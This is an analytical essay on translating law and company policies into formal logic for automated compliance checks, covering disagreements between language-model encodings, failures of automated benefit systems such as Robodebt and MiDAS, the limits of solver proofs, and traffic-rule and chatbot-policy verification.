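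In one story, a fictional company, SecureBio, sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by biometric data to infer race. The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The encodings by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 exempt any categorisation for law enforcement. Those by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 exempt it only if the data was lawfully acquired, so they prohibit the system. The ninth model's encoding did not contain this choice.

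This is a syntactic ambiguity like the one in "no bicycles or scooters with motors", and lawyers disagree about it too. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. If SecureBio checked its product against GPT-5.4's encoding, it would get a valid proof that Article 5 allows the product, while a regulator using Claude's encoding would get a valid proof that Article 5 bans it. Neither encoder made an error, so examining the proofs more closely would not settle the disagreement.

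In another story, Maria joins a gym, and during the meeting the manager improvises a clause that caps the gym's liability for injuries at €500. She cannot change it, and the gym cannot prove that she negotiated it. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term always counts as not negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it, and a business that claims to have negotiated a standard term has to prove it. Kimi K2.5 combined these two provisions with "and", so Maria's clause counted as negotiated because the manager had not drafted it in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 combined them with "or" and found the clause unfair.

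Vernie and Grabmair call Kimi's version an encoding error because the burden of proof is a procedural protection for consumers, not an extra condition they must meet. They report no commentator who defends Kimi's reading, so a lawyer can simply correct the formula.

But GLM-5.1's encoding is also wrong, although it gave the right answer. Like Kimi's, it treats the two provisions as a complete definition of "not individually negotiated", whereas the directive only describes one situation in which a clause always counts as such. A clause can also count in other situations. Maria's is arguably an example, since it was not a standard term and the rule on proof may not apply to it. The simplest argument for her is that she had no influence over the clause, regardless of who wrote it or when. The method cannot find this mistake by comparing the two encodings, because it only searches for cases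 on which they differ.

Agreement between encodings is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, especially when the encoders share habits or lack the same information. All nine models received only the text of the provision, not the recitals, guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would consult.

A lawyer's verdict on one story is also limited evidence. Vernie and Grabmair did not check whether each story faithfully matched its edge case, and a lawyer who approves the outcome of Maria's case under GLM-5.1's encoding would miss the encoding's fault.

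### Do precise instructions help?

All nine models had the same several paragraphs of instructions on how finely to divide conditions, how to label them and which operators to use, yet only about half of the comparable pairs matched. These instructions governed the form of the encoding, but to remove differences in the answers, instructions have to cover how to interpret the law.

For the speeding programs, it might read "issue one ticket for each unbroken stretch more than 5 km/h above the limit". Programs that follow it would differ much less than the 52 did. They could still issue different numbers of tickets for the invented drive if the driver's speed had dipped below the threshold for one second, because the instruction doesn't specify how long a dip has to last to end a stretch. It also doesn't cover a stretch that continues into a zone with a different limit. The author could add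 a sentence for each of these cases, but an instruction that left programmers nothing to decide would itself be an encoding of the law, written in English.

The programmers then agree because the author of the instruction has made the choices for them. A different author might have chosen a tolerance of 10 km/h and produced programs that agree equally well but let twice as much speeding pass. Robohub reports that Shay and her co-authors therefore warn against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors, since details that look minor need a decision by someone with real authority to make rules. They propose a body that sets standards for automated enforcement, and code open to inspection. Harry Surden, who moderated the discussion of their paper, pointed out that companies already code law without such a body. The American tax software TurboTax contains many judgments about the law, and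 the tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

Instructions can also fail because they are unclear to the programmer. In the bankruptcy experiment, law students wrote plans to settle the interpretation in advance, but many were vague, and several programmers had to guess what was missing. The only mixed team that succeeded had a plan that was almost a program.

This suggests having people or models encode the law independently before anyone writes the detailed instructions. Comparing their encodings can turn up questions that the author of the instructions might not think of, like the one about police use of biometrics. Lawyers can then settle each question on the record, and the encoders can revise their work. Vernie and Grabmair are working on a version of this loop in which the stories feed back into the models' drafting. They also suggest using the same comparison on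 encodings by people and on a statute before and after an amendment.

Even then, someone has to supply the answers, and a court may later reject them. If every model's prompt had included the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, the models would probably have agreed about SecureBio. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, and if it rejected the Commission's reading, all the encodings would be wrong.

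## Errors in automated tax and benefit systems

Governments have applied encodings of tax and benefit law to hundreds of thousands of people, and courts and official inquiries have examined several that went wrong. The code was at fault in only some of these cases, though critics often cite them as proof that law should not become code. In the others, the fault lay in the legal interpretation, the facts that officials entered into the program, or the law itself.

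### Rules that were never law

The clearest example of a failed encoding is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state introduced in September 2004 to decide who qualified for food stamps, public health insurance and other support. Danielle Citron (2008) reports in *Technological Due Process* that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One rule applied income and asset limits to patients with breast or cervical cancer who sought public health insurance, although no law authorised those limits. The system also had staff ask food stamp applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that, as Escher and colleagues point out, appears in no legal text or supplementary guidance.

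If the law grants insurance to anyone with a certain diagnosis, but the code also requires savings below a limit, the code wrongly denies patients who have the diagnosis and savings above the limit. Anyone who compared the code with the regulations could find this error, but few people are in a position to do so. Escher and colleagues explain that such systems are often proprietary and closed to inspection, that applicants may not know what the law entitles them to, and that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids.

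Citron's main objection is that programmers can change rules without the authority to do so. An agency normally has to publish a rule change and invite comments, but a programmer who mistranslates a rule changes it with no announcement.

A second, independent encoding can expose such mistakes. When Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko encoded the French family benefits in Catala, they found an error in the official implementation, which was already in use. It was one bug in one benefit, but it came to light only because they encoded the legal text again.

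### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held income totals for longer periods. The scheme divided each total evenly over the fortnights in its period and compared the result with what the person had reported, a procedure called income averaging (Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*).

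In a simplified example, a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 in that fortnight. A student with no earnings receives it from July to December, then graduates and works full time from January to June for $2,000 a fortnight, without claiming anything. She has reported everything correctly. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the tax office records an income of $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

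| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $600 | None |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $600 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $175 | She made no claim |

The scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid $425 in each of 13 fortnights, and would demand $5,525 that she doesn't owe. Both calculations use the same correct benefit formula, so the error comes only from the earnings entered into it.

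Averaging gives the correct result when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explains in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people outside standard full-time work, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Averaging can also overstate what a claimant is due. Someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and $300 in the next is due $600 and then $525, but the formula gives $600 both times because it uses average earnings of $150.

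Of the five steps, the scheme failed at describing the facts. But it also had a rule for missing facts. Once the comparison had produced a discrepancy, the recipient had to explain it, and if she did not provide enough information, the department determined that she owed the money. Robodebt therefore assigned debts in cases where a solver, given the benefit formula and the annual income but no fortnightly earnings, could prove neither that the recipient owed a debt nor that she didn't.

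According to passages of the Royal Commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, officials had previously used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their actual income. The scheme applied it automatically whenever the recipient gave no acceptable alternative information, and was expected to need no compliance officer in most cases.

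The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the income provisions of the Social Security Act. The government had already conceded this. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) declared the debts invalid where officials had relied solely on averaging, without other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income. A rule requiring such evidence would be easy to encode, but its absence was not a programmer's oversight. Late in 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the method of assessing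 income would not change. A reviewer who compared the software with the approved policy of raising debts from averages would have found that it worked as the policy's authors intended.

Under Robodebt, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion (in Australian dollars) against about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. It later promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 it agreed to pay a further $112 million to settle a class action. Documents uncovered by the Royal Commission then supported a new allegation, that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. This led to a second settlement, approved by Federal Court judge Beach on 23 June 2026, under which the government will pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. *Robodebt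 victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (SBS News, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. A company that funded part of the litigation has gone to the appeals court over its payout, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

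### Silence as evidence of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with harsher consequences. From October 2013 to August 2015, its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports and decided whether any difference was fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. If a man earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost his job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other nine, the system could credit him with $400 in every week, and he would appear to have lied about those nine weeks.

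The software then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally provided false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

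Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional false statement. "Intentional" is an input predicate, and MiDAS set it to true by default. The system therefore got the facts wrong, as Robodebt did, and also misinterpreted the statute, which cannot reasonably be read to treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent. Spreading the wages correctly would have removed many false accusations, but the system would still have accused claimants of fraud if they had made an honest mistake and missed the questionnaire.

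The agency later reviewed its decisions. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Robert Charette, 2018) reports that about 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings the software made alone were wrong, or roughly 34,000 false accusations. An earlier review of about 22,000 cases had put the error rate at 93 per cent. Where staff had taken some part in the decision, 44 per cent of 22,589 findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. The 44 per cent error rate does show that human involvement is a weak safeguard when the person starts from the computer's accusation.

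In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had taken their property without a fair procedure. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could sue the state for damages under its constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement received final approval in 2024, about nine years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Two wages in one month

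In Britain, a court found fault with the Universal Credit system even though it had calculated awards as the law required. Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, is assessed monthly. Each claimant's assessment period starts on the same day every month, and the award depends on the earnings received in that period. Employers report pay to the tax authority electronically, so the software can calculate most awards without input from the claimant.

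Danielle Johnson's employer paid her on the last working day of the month, and her assessment period ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. For instance, because 31 August 2019 was a Saturday, an employee in her position received one salary on Wednesday 31 July and the next on Friday 30 August, both within a single assessment period. The following period, from 31 August to 29 September, contained no salary.

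Some claimants can earn a certain amount before their benefit starts to fall, but they lose that allowance for any month without earnings. For example, a claimant with a full award of £1,200, monthly earnings of £1,000 and an allowance of £200 loses 63p of benefit for each pound earned above the allowance.

- With one salary in each period, the deduction is 0.63 × (£1,000 − £200) = £504 each time. Over two periods she receives £696 + £696 = £1,392.
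- With both salaries in the same period, the deduction is 0.63 × (£2,000 − £200) = £1,134, followed by no deduction. She receives £66 + £1,200 = £1,266.

She loses £126 only because of how the dates fall. If this happens four times a year, she loses about £500. She also has to live for a month on an award of £66, which is a serious problem if she has already spent the extra salary on rent.

In 2019 the High Court held that the department had misread its own regulations, because earned income "in respect of" an assessment period could differ from the income received in that period. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the department had applied the regulations correctly, but that its refusal to make an exception for people in Johnson's position was irrational and therefore unlawful. The department had argued, among other things, that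 it needed a clear rule that its automated system could apply. In November 2020 it amended the regulations so that it could move a salary into a neighbouring period.

In the Court of Appeal's view, none of the five steps had gone wrong. The software used the correct reading, dates and arithmetic, and a solver that checked Johnson's award against a faithful encoding of the regulations would have certified it every month. A general instruction about averaging would not have helped either, because the mistake in Robodebt was to spread income over too long a period, while Johnson would have been better off if the department had averaged her earnings over two months. Lawmakers decide which period to use, and a programmer who averaged her earnings in 2019 would have been breaking the regulations.

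### The Dutch childcare benefits

A legal rule caused the financial ruin in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although the scandal is often blamed on an algorithm. Parents received a benefit towards the cost of childcare and had to pay a share themselves. For years, the tax administration reclaimed the entire benefit for a year if parents could not show that they had paid their full share, or if other paperwork was missing. For example, a family that received €10,000 and owed a contribution of €1,500, but could document only €1,300, had to repay the full €10,000. A proportionate correction would have been based on the missing €200. Tens of thousands of parents faced such demands, and many fell into lasting debt.

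The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the same legislation allowed proportionate recovery. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the legislature and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021.

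Software helped to decide which families came under scrutiny. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications for the risk of errors and counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed the applications with high scores but received no explanation of them. Using nationality this way was wrong in itself, but the size of the demands came from the all-or-nothing rule. If the administration had picked families by lottery, different people would have faced demands just as large.

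An encoder translating this law in 2018 could have used the formula "any shortfall means that the whole benefit is repayable". A careful lawyer would probably have approved it, because it matched the highest court's reading at the time. In October 2019 the court changed its reading and the formula was wrong, although Parliament had not amended the statute. One could say that the encoding stopped being faithful then or that it never had been, but the difference matters little to the parents. A proof of compliance issued in 2018 would have shown only that the tax administration was following a reading that the court later abandoned.

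### One error, many cases

All these systems made the same kind of decision repeatedly, which changes the effect of a mistake. If an agency decides a million claims a year and its caseworkers make random slips in 2 per cent of them, 20,000 people receive a wrong decision. If a program instead applies a rule that is wrong only for students, and students make up 2 per cent of claimants, the total is also 20,000. A person affected by a caseworker's slip can ask another caseworker to look again and will probably get the right answer. But the program's errors all fall on students, who get the same wrong answer each time they apply, this year and next.

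A caseworker may also notice that a result makes no sense, such as a debt for months in which the person had no job. In the cases above, officials had removed the person who would have interpreted the rule before it took effect, which is the danger Diver sees in self-executing code. Removing that person was a policy decision, since checking each case by hand would have used up the savings Robodebt was meant to produce.

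A bad instruction in a manual produces uniform errors much as faulty code does, as another Australian case shows. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, followed an internal policy of spreading the pay evenly over the days. According to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025), the resulting unlawful debts came to $4.31 billion and affected almost three million people. The median debt was only $330, and the debts were 19 years old on average. Errors this small per person are easy to miss because few people will go to court over $330, and this one lasted for decades with many human staff involved.

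A program applies the same rules to every case, which makes errors easier for an auditor to find and to trace to everyone affected. If a rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of a hundred, a random sample of 300 cases will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. An auditor sampling caseworkers' decisions would find a similar number of mistakes, but they would be unrelated, so the auditor would learn little about which other files were wrong. Michigan could review every automatic fraud finding because the software had recorded them all. The Australian court could deal with the debts of 433,000 people in one set of declarations, without hearing from each person, because the debts shared a single defect, whereas a claimant whose caseworker had added up the payslips wrongly would have needed her own judgment.

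Australia's scheme continued long after its error had been found. The tribunal that heard social security appeals rejected averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running. The department did not appeal, so the cases stayed at a level of the tribunal that did not publish its rulings. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt while the program went on producing others. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report by the Australian financial regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It continued for almost three more years. An appeal system designed to correct individual mistakes has no obvious way to report a repeated one to whoever maintains the code.

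How easily a repeated error can be corrected depends on which step went wrong. Colorado could fix a wrong rule by editing it and rerunning the affected applications, because the applicants' details were already in the system. Britain had to change the regulations before it could change the software. Correcting a wrong fact is slower, since the right one may not be on file. Editing Robodebt's code could not have recovered a student's earnings for a particular fortnight, because the tax office had never held that figure. The payslip debts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The government must recalculate them all using a court-approved method, including the 91 per cent by value already repaid, and many of the payslips would now be about two decades old.

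## What a proof of compliance proves

A proof of compliance establishes that a verdict follows from an encoding of the law and a description of the facts. Concluding that the action is lawful requires further premises, which the solver cannot supply. If Colorado had added a solver to its benefits system, the solver could have proved that a cancer patient with savings did not qualify for health insurance. The proof would have been valid, because the verdict follows from the asset limits that the programmers had wrongly put into the code.

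### The conditional guarantee

Let E be the encoding, F the description of the facts and *a* the planned action. B(*a*) means that *a* breaks the law, and the symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows from those on its left. The full guarantee is:

(E ∧ F ⊢ ¬B(*a*)) ∧ (E is faithful) ∧ (F is true) ∧ (the agent does *a*) → the agent acts lawfully

Only the first bracket is a matter of logic. For the park robot on the street route, E is B ↔ (V ∧ P), and F consists of V and not-P. The proof of not-B is short and anyone can check it, but it would remain valid in three cases where the robot breaks the byelaw. The council might have extended the park over the pavement last month, which would make F false. The robot might have met roadworks and driven through the park gate, so that it was no longer doing *a*. Or the encoder might have overlooked a second clause that keeps vehicles off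 the pavement outside the gates, which would make E unfaithful to the byelaw.

The specification gap lies in the premise that E is faithful, and formalized mathematics has the same gap. Better solvers do not narrow it, because they work only on the first bracket. Some recent papers acknowledge this limit. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves in Lean that a guardrail for AI agents applies its policy correctly. It states that the guarantee is relative to the reviewed specification and trusted inputs, and assumes that every consequential action passes through the guardrail.

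### Adding up the errors

Leaving aside departures from the checked action, a false approval needs at least one error in the encoding, the facts or the solver. Its probability is therefore at most the sum of the three:

P(false approval) ≤ P(encoding error) + P(factual error) + P(solver error)

The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. Suppose the chances are 8, 2 and 0.0001 per cent, which add up to 10.0001 per cent. A perfect solver would reduce the total to 10 per cent, while halving the chance of an encoding error would reduce it to about 6 per cent.

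The 8 per cent is close to a measured error rate. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) translated policies from 16 sources, including OpenAI and Meta, into logic, and a language model judged 92.06 per cent of the formulas accurate. A human lawyer might have judged more or fewer of them accurate. The error rate is also per formula, so if a verdict depends on five formulas, each with an 8 per cent chance of error, the encoding term alone can reach 40 per cent. The true risk is usually lower than the bound, since a wrong formula may not affect the case.

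An experiment at IBM shows the encoding and factual terms separately. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate several sets of rules into logic once. Four other models then extracted the facts from each question, and a solver computed the answer. On airline baggage fees, three of the models reached accuracies between 0.94 and 1.00, but the smallest reached only 0.61. All four used the same encoding and solver, so the difference came from the facts they extracted. On income tax, all four scored exactly 0.31. Four different models are unlikely to misread facts equally often, so the shared encoding is the more likely cause, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their encodings. The formal step still helped, since no model scored above 0.10 on the tax questions without it.

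Software verification has the same limit. The system in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) judges whether a program meets its specification and abstains when it has no proof to support a verdict. Its verdicts were correct 92 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a language model that simply gave its opinion. The other 8 per cent of its verdicts were wrong despite having supporting proofs.

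### Valid proofs that mislead

Contradictory premises allow a solver to prove anything, so a careful system looks for contradictions before it looks for a proof. Doing this once, when the encoding is finished, is not enough. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, present a system from Amazon Web Services that translates company policies into logic and checks chatbots' answers against them. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues applied it to Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The language model missed the connection and wrote two separate rules:

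- flight operated ∧ passenger did not travel → no refund
- airline denied boarding → refund

These rules are consistent on their own, but they contradict each other when applied to a passenger whom the airline turned away from a flight that then took off. For that passenger, a system that only searched for proofs could have certified both "you get a refund" and "you get nothing". Amazon's system first checks whether the facts of each question are consistent with the rules, and here it returned "impossible", along with the two rules responsible.

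Other proofs mislead because they omit a premise that lawyers take for granted. Suppose a contract allows a consultancy to share a client's documents "with its employees", and an agent plans to send them to an employee who is leaving next week for the client's main rival. A solver working from the text proves that the contract allows it. A lawyer would probably read in a condition that the employee needs the documents for the client's project, which the drafters thought too obvious to write down. Language models tend to err differently, by filling gaps without mentioning it. Wang and Gilpin found that the models' dominant error was to accept conclusions that the text alone did not support, which they call "assumption injection". If a model adds such an assumption to an encoding, the proof succeeds but depends on a premise that no lawyer has approved.

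A proof can also be about the wrong property. An earlier research group wrote 88 safety rules for an agent that works with medical records, and hand-coded guardrails for 23 of them. With the guardrails on, the rate of unsafe sessions in ordinary tasks fell from 23 per cent to zero, but the zero covers only those 23 rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to encode more of the same policy and replayed the sessions that had passed the guardrails. Their encoding blocked 167 of the 300 ordinary sessions. This does not mean that the agent misbehaved 167 times, because the encoding blocked 85 of the 86 sessions in which the agent tried to change a record, one fewer than a single rule banning all changes would have blocked.

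### Encodings stricter than the law

Defenders of formal checks have a good answer to the specification gap, which is that the encoding need not be exact. An agent stays within the law if its encoding never permits what the law forbids, even if the encoding also forbids some lawful things. For every defensible reading R of the law and every action *a*, the encoding has to satisfy:

E permits *a* → R permits *a*

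A proof that E permits an action then shows that the action is lawful on every reading, so nobody has to predict which one a court would choose. For the park robot, a strict encoding could treat every machine as a vehicle and count the pavement along the fence as part of the park. It would still let the robot use the pavement on the other side of the road. That route is lawful on the motor, passenger and danger readings of "vehicle", and on the eccentric reading that extends the park to the fence-side pavement. The operator gives up the £5 that crossing the park would have saved.

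A solver can test whether an encoding E is strict. For each reading R, it searches for an action that E permits and R forbids. If none exists, E is strict with respect to R. The test is worthwhile because encoding errors can easily make E too permissive. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that language models could explain access rules consistently and still fail to reproduce equivalent ones, and warns that small deviations can silently make a policy over-permissive. The test does not cover readings that nobody listed or mistakes in encoding the listed ones.

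Strictness works best when the agent can err on the safe side of the law, as it can with a maximum speed, and has a lawful alternative with few drawbacks. Sankar and colleagues tested a very strict setting, in which customer-service and other agents could read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attempts to manipulate the agents fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents' success rate at legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because many of those tasks required changing records. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required this, the agents' success rate stayed at about 75 per cent.

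Under some laws, such as the rules on which debts survive bankruptcy, an agent can't guarantee compliance by erring in one direction. Where refusing is unlawful, as in the conflict between the park and pavement byelaws, a stricter ban only makes the agent breach the other duty more often.

A less obvious failure occurs when one word appears in both a ban and a permission. Suppose another byelaw allows vehicles to use the bus lane. Counting the robot as a vehicle is cautious for the park but not for the bus lane, because a court might decide that the robot is not a vehicle and has no right to be there. No single value of V is safe for both. The encoder needs two predicates, "possibly a vehicle" for bans and "certainly a vehicle" for permissions, and has to choose the right one wherever the word occurs. In a statute that uses one definition in dozens of sections, this is laborious and easy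 to get wrong.

Agents that follow rules strictly also annoy people. When the car-parts supplier Delphi sent a prototype self-driving Audi from San Francisco to New York, the car kept to every speed limit even when this held up traffic, and other drivers made indecent gestures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*. Alain Kornhauser, director of Princeton's transportation programme, pointed out that drivers treat a limit of 55 miles per hour as permission to drive at 64. Mondl and colleagues report that overly restrictive policies for software agents similarly lead developers to switch the protection off entirely.

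### How a "sufficient distance" becomes a number

Traffic law is one of the main areas where researchers have used formal proofs of compliance. They usually write the rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "at every moment". Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff note in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front but does not clearly define that distance. German law is a little more specific, generally requiring a distance large enough for the driver to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

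*SanDRA* (2025), a system for automated driving, uses a formula that turns the German rule into metres. With the signs simplified, it is:

d = v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + v·t

Here v is the car's speed, b is its strongest braking, w and c are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's reaction time. The formula takes the car's braking distance, subtracts that of the vehicle ahead, and adds the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. In simplified form, the encoding requires G(another vehicle is ahead → the gap is larger than d).

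Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s². With a reaction time of one second, d = 56.25 − 45 + 30 = 41.25 metres. A computer might react in 0.3 seconds, which gives 56.25 − 45 + 9 = 20.25 metres. The car could then follow at 21 metres with a valid proof that it keeps a safe distance. German drivers learn to leave half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 metres at this speed, and the German schedule of fines sets a penalty for gaps below half of that, or 27 metres, unless they are only momentary. The physics is right, but the encoding is more permissive than the law as the authorities apply it. Requiring a gap of 54 metres would avoid the problem.

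The encoder also has to choose a time operator. The German rule contains the word "generally", whereas G ("always") allows no exceptions. If another driver cuts in, the car immediately violates the formula through no fault of its own, and no action it could take would comply. The encoder can add an exception for the next few seconds but has to decide how many.

Temporal logic can also return a number for how well a trajectory satisfies a rule, rather than only true or false. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses such numbers, called robustness measures. A car with a gap of 50 metres and a required distance of 41.25 metres has a margin of 8.75 metres. If its radar is never off by more than two metres, measurement error cannot change the verdict, so the margin reduces the factual term of the error bound.

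Most of this work has involved few lawyers. When Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reviewed earlier formalizations of traffic rules, they found only two that had taken court decisions and lawyers' feedback into account. They also note that RSS, a widely formalized set of safety rules for automated cars, has no legal basis. A proof that a car follows RSS may be good evidence that it is safe, but it does not prove that the car complies with any traffic law. Formalizations are also limited by their vocabulary. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates sentences into temporal logic with several language models, reached 96 to 100 per cent accuracy on two cleaned-up benchmarks. On real driving law, its main limitation was that the vocabulary lacked the basic conditions the rules refer to. For example, a formula cannot require a car to wait for a pedestrian who intends to cross unless some predicate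 expresses that intention.

Rizaldi and Althoff argue in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle that provably always satisfies the requirements in the legal texts "cannot be held responsible in a collision". But they formalized only a subset of the Vienna Convention's rules, for motorway driving. In many legal systems, a driver who breaks no specific traffic rule can still be liable for carelessness, such as not braking for a child who is plainly about to run into the road. A proof could be useful evidence in such a case, but the court would still have to decide whether the encoded rules were all that the law required.

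### Personal data

Privacy law contains both rules with a safe side and rules without one. Under the GDPR, an organisation that discovers a data breach must notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. An agent that always notifies within 72 hours satisfies this deadline on any reading of "feasible" or "unlikely", though it will file some unnecessary notifications. The right to erasure has no safe side, because an agent that deletes data whenever somebody asks would also delete invoices that tax law requires the company to keep.

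Access-control policies are programs that determine who may open which record, and they are easier to check than the law behind them. But a policy that passes every automatic check can still give wrong answers. In *Reparo* (2026), language models wrote such policies in three languages and repaired them until a validator accepted them, which it did in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. The policies' decisions on test requests matched the expected ones in 98.2 to 99.6 per cent of cases in OpenFGA, but only 82.0 to 86.5 per cent in Cedar and 76.3 to 80.2 per cent in Rego.

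Many privacy rules also depend on why somebody wants the data, which logs do not record. The medical policy that Mondl and colleagues encoded allows access only for patient care. A program can check that a request has "patient care" in the purpose field, but an employee who is just curious can enter the same words.

### Company policies

Bayless and colleagues report that their Amazon system "exceeds 99% soundness". It encodes the policy once, so people can correct the encoding before reusing it, whereas many earlier systems translate the rules again with every question. Several language models translate each question and answer into logic. A solver compares the translations and tests the claim against the encoded policy.

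An and colleagues illustrate this with an invented policy on park admission. Admission costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and come in multiples of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25 per cent. A tax of 10 per cent applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

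Without credits, she would pay 0.6 × $37.50 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. Two Claude models followed this calculation and accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver found that using credits is cheaper. The fee rises to 0.75 × $37.50 + $10 = $38.125, but she can buy $15 worth of credits for $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. Her total is then $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, so she can get in.

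Solvers are good at searching all the combinations, and the models failed at it. But the result also depends on how the tax is encoded, which here is as a tax on the money the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the admission fee instead, it is $3.81, the total with credits is $35.94, and the chatbot was right. "The final expense" could mean either, and a solver would give a correct proof under each reading.

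The 99 per cent figure is for soundness, which An and colleagues define as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. Their test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents. People had written the original answers, and the researchers made some of them wrong, for instance by removing a condition or reversing the claim. The system judged each pair three times, using encodings that no person had corrected. Of the 1,689 decisions, 10 were wrong approvals, which gives a soundness of 99.4 per cent. But the system gave only 179 approvals, so about one in 18 was wrong. It also approved only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers. A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100 per cent, and An and colleagues call the measure incomplete on its own.

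They chose this measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. A customer who has received an approval would care more about the share of approvals that are wrong, which was one in 18. On that measure, the system did only slightly better than a panel of three language models without a solver, whose approvals were wrong about one time in 13. The panel also approved more than twice as many of the correct answers. The test measured agreement with policy documents, not whether the policies were lawful, and an airline's refund policy may well be unlawful.

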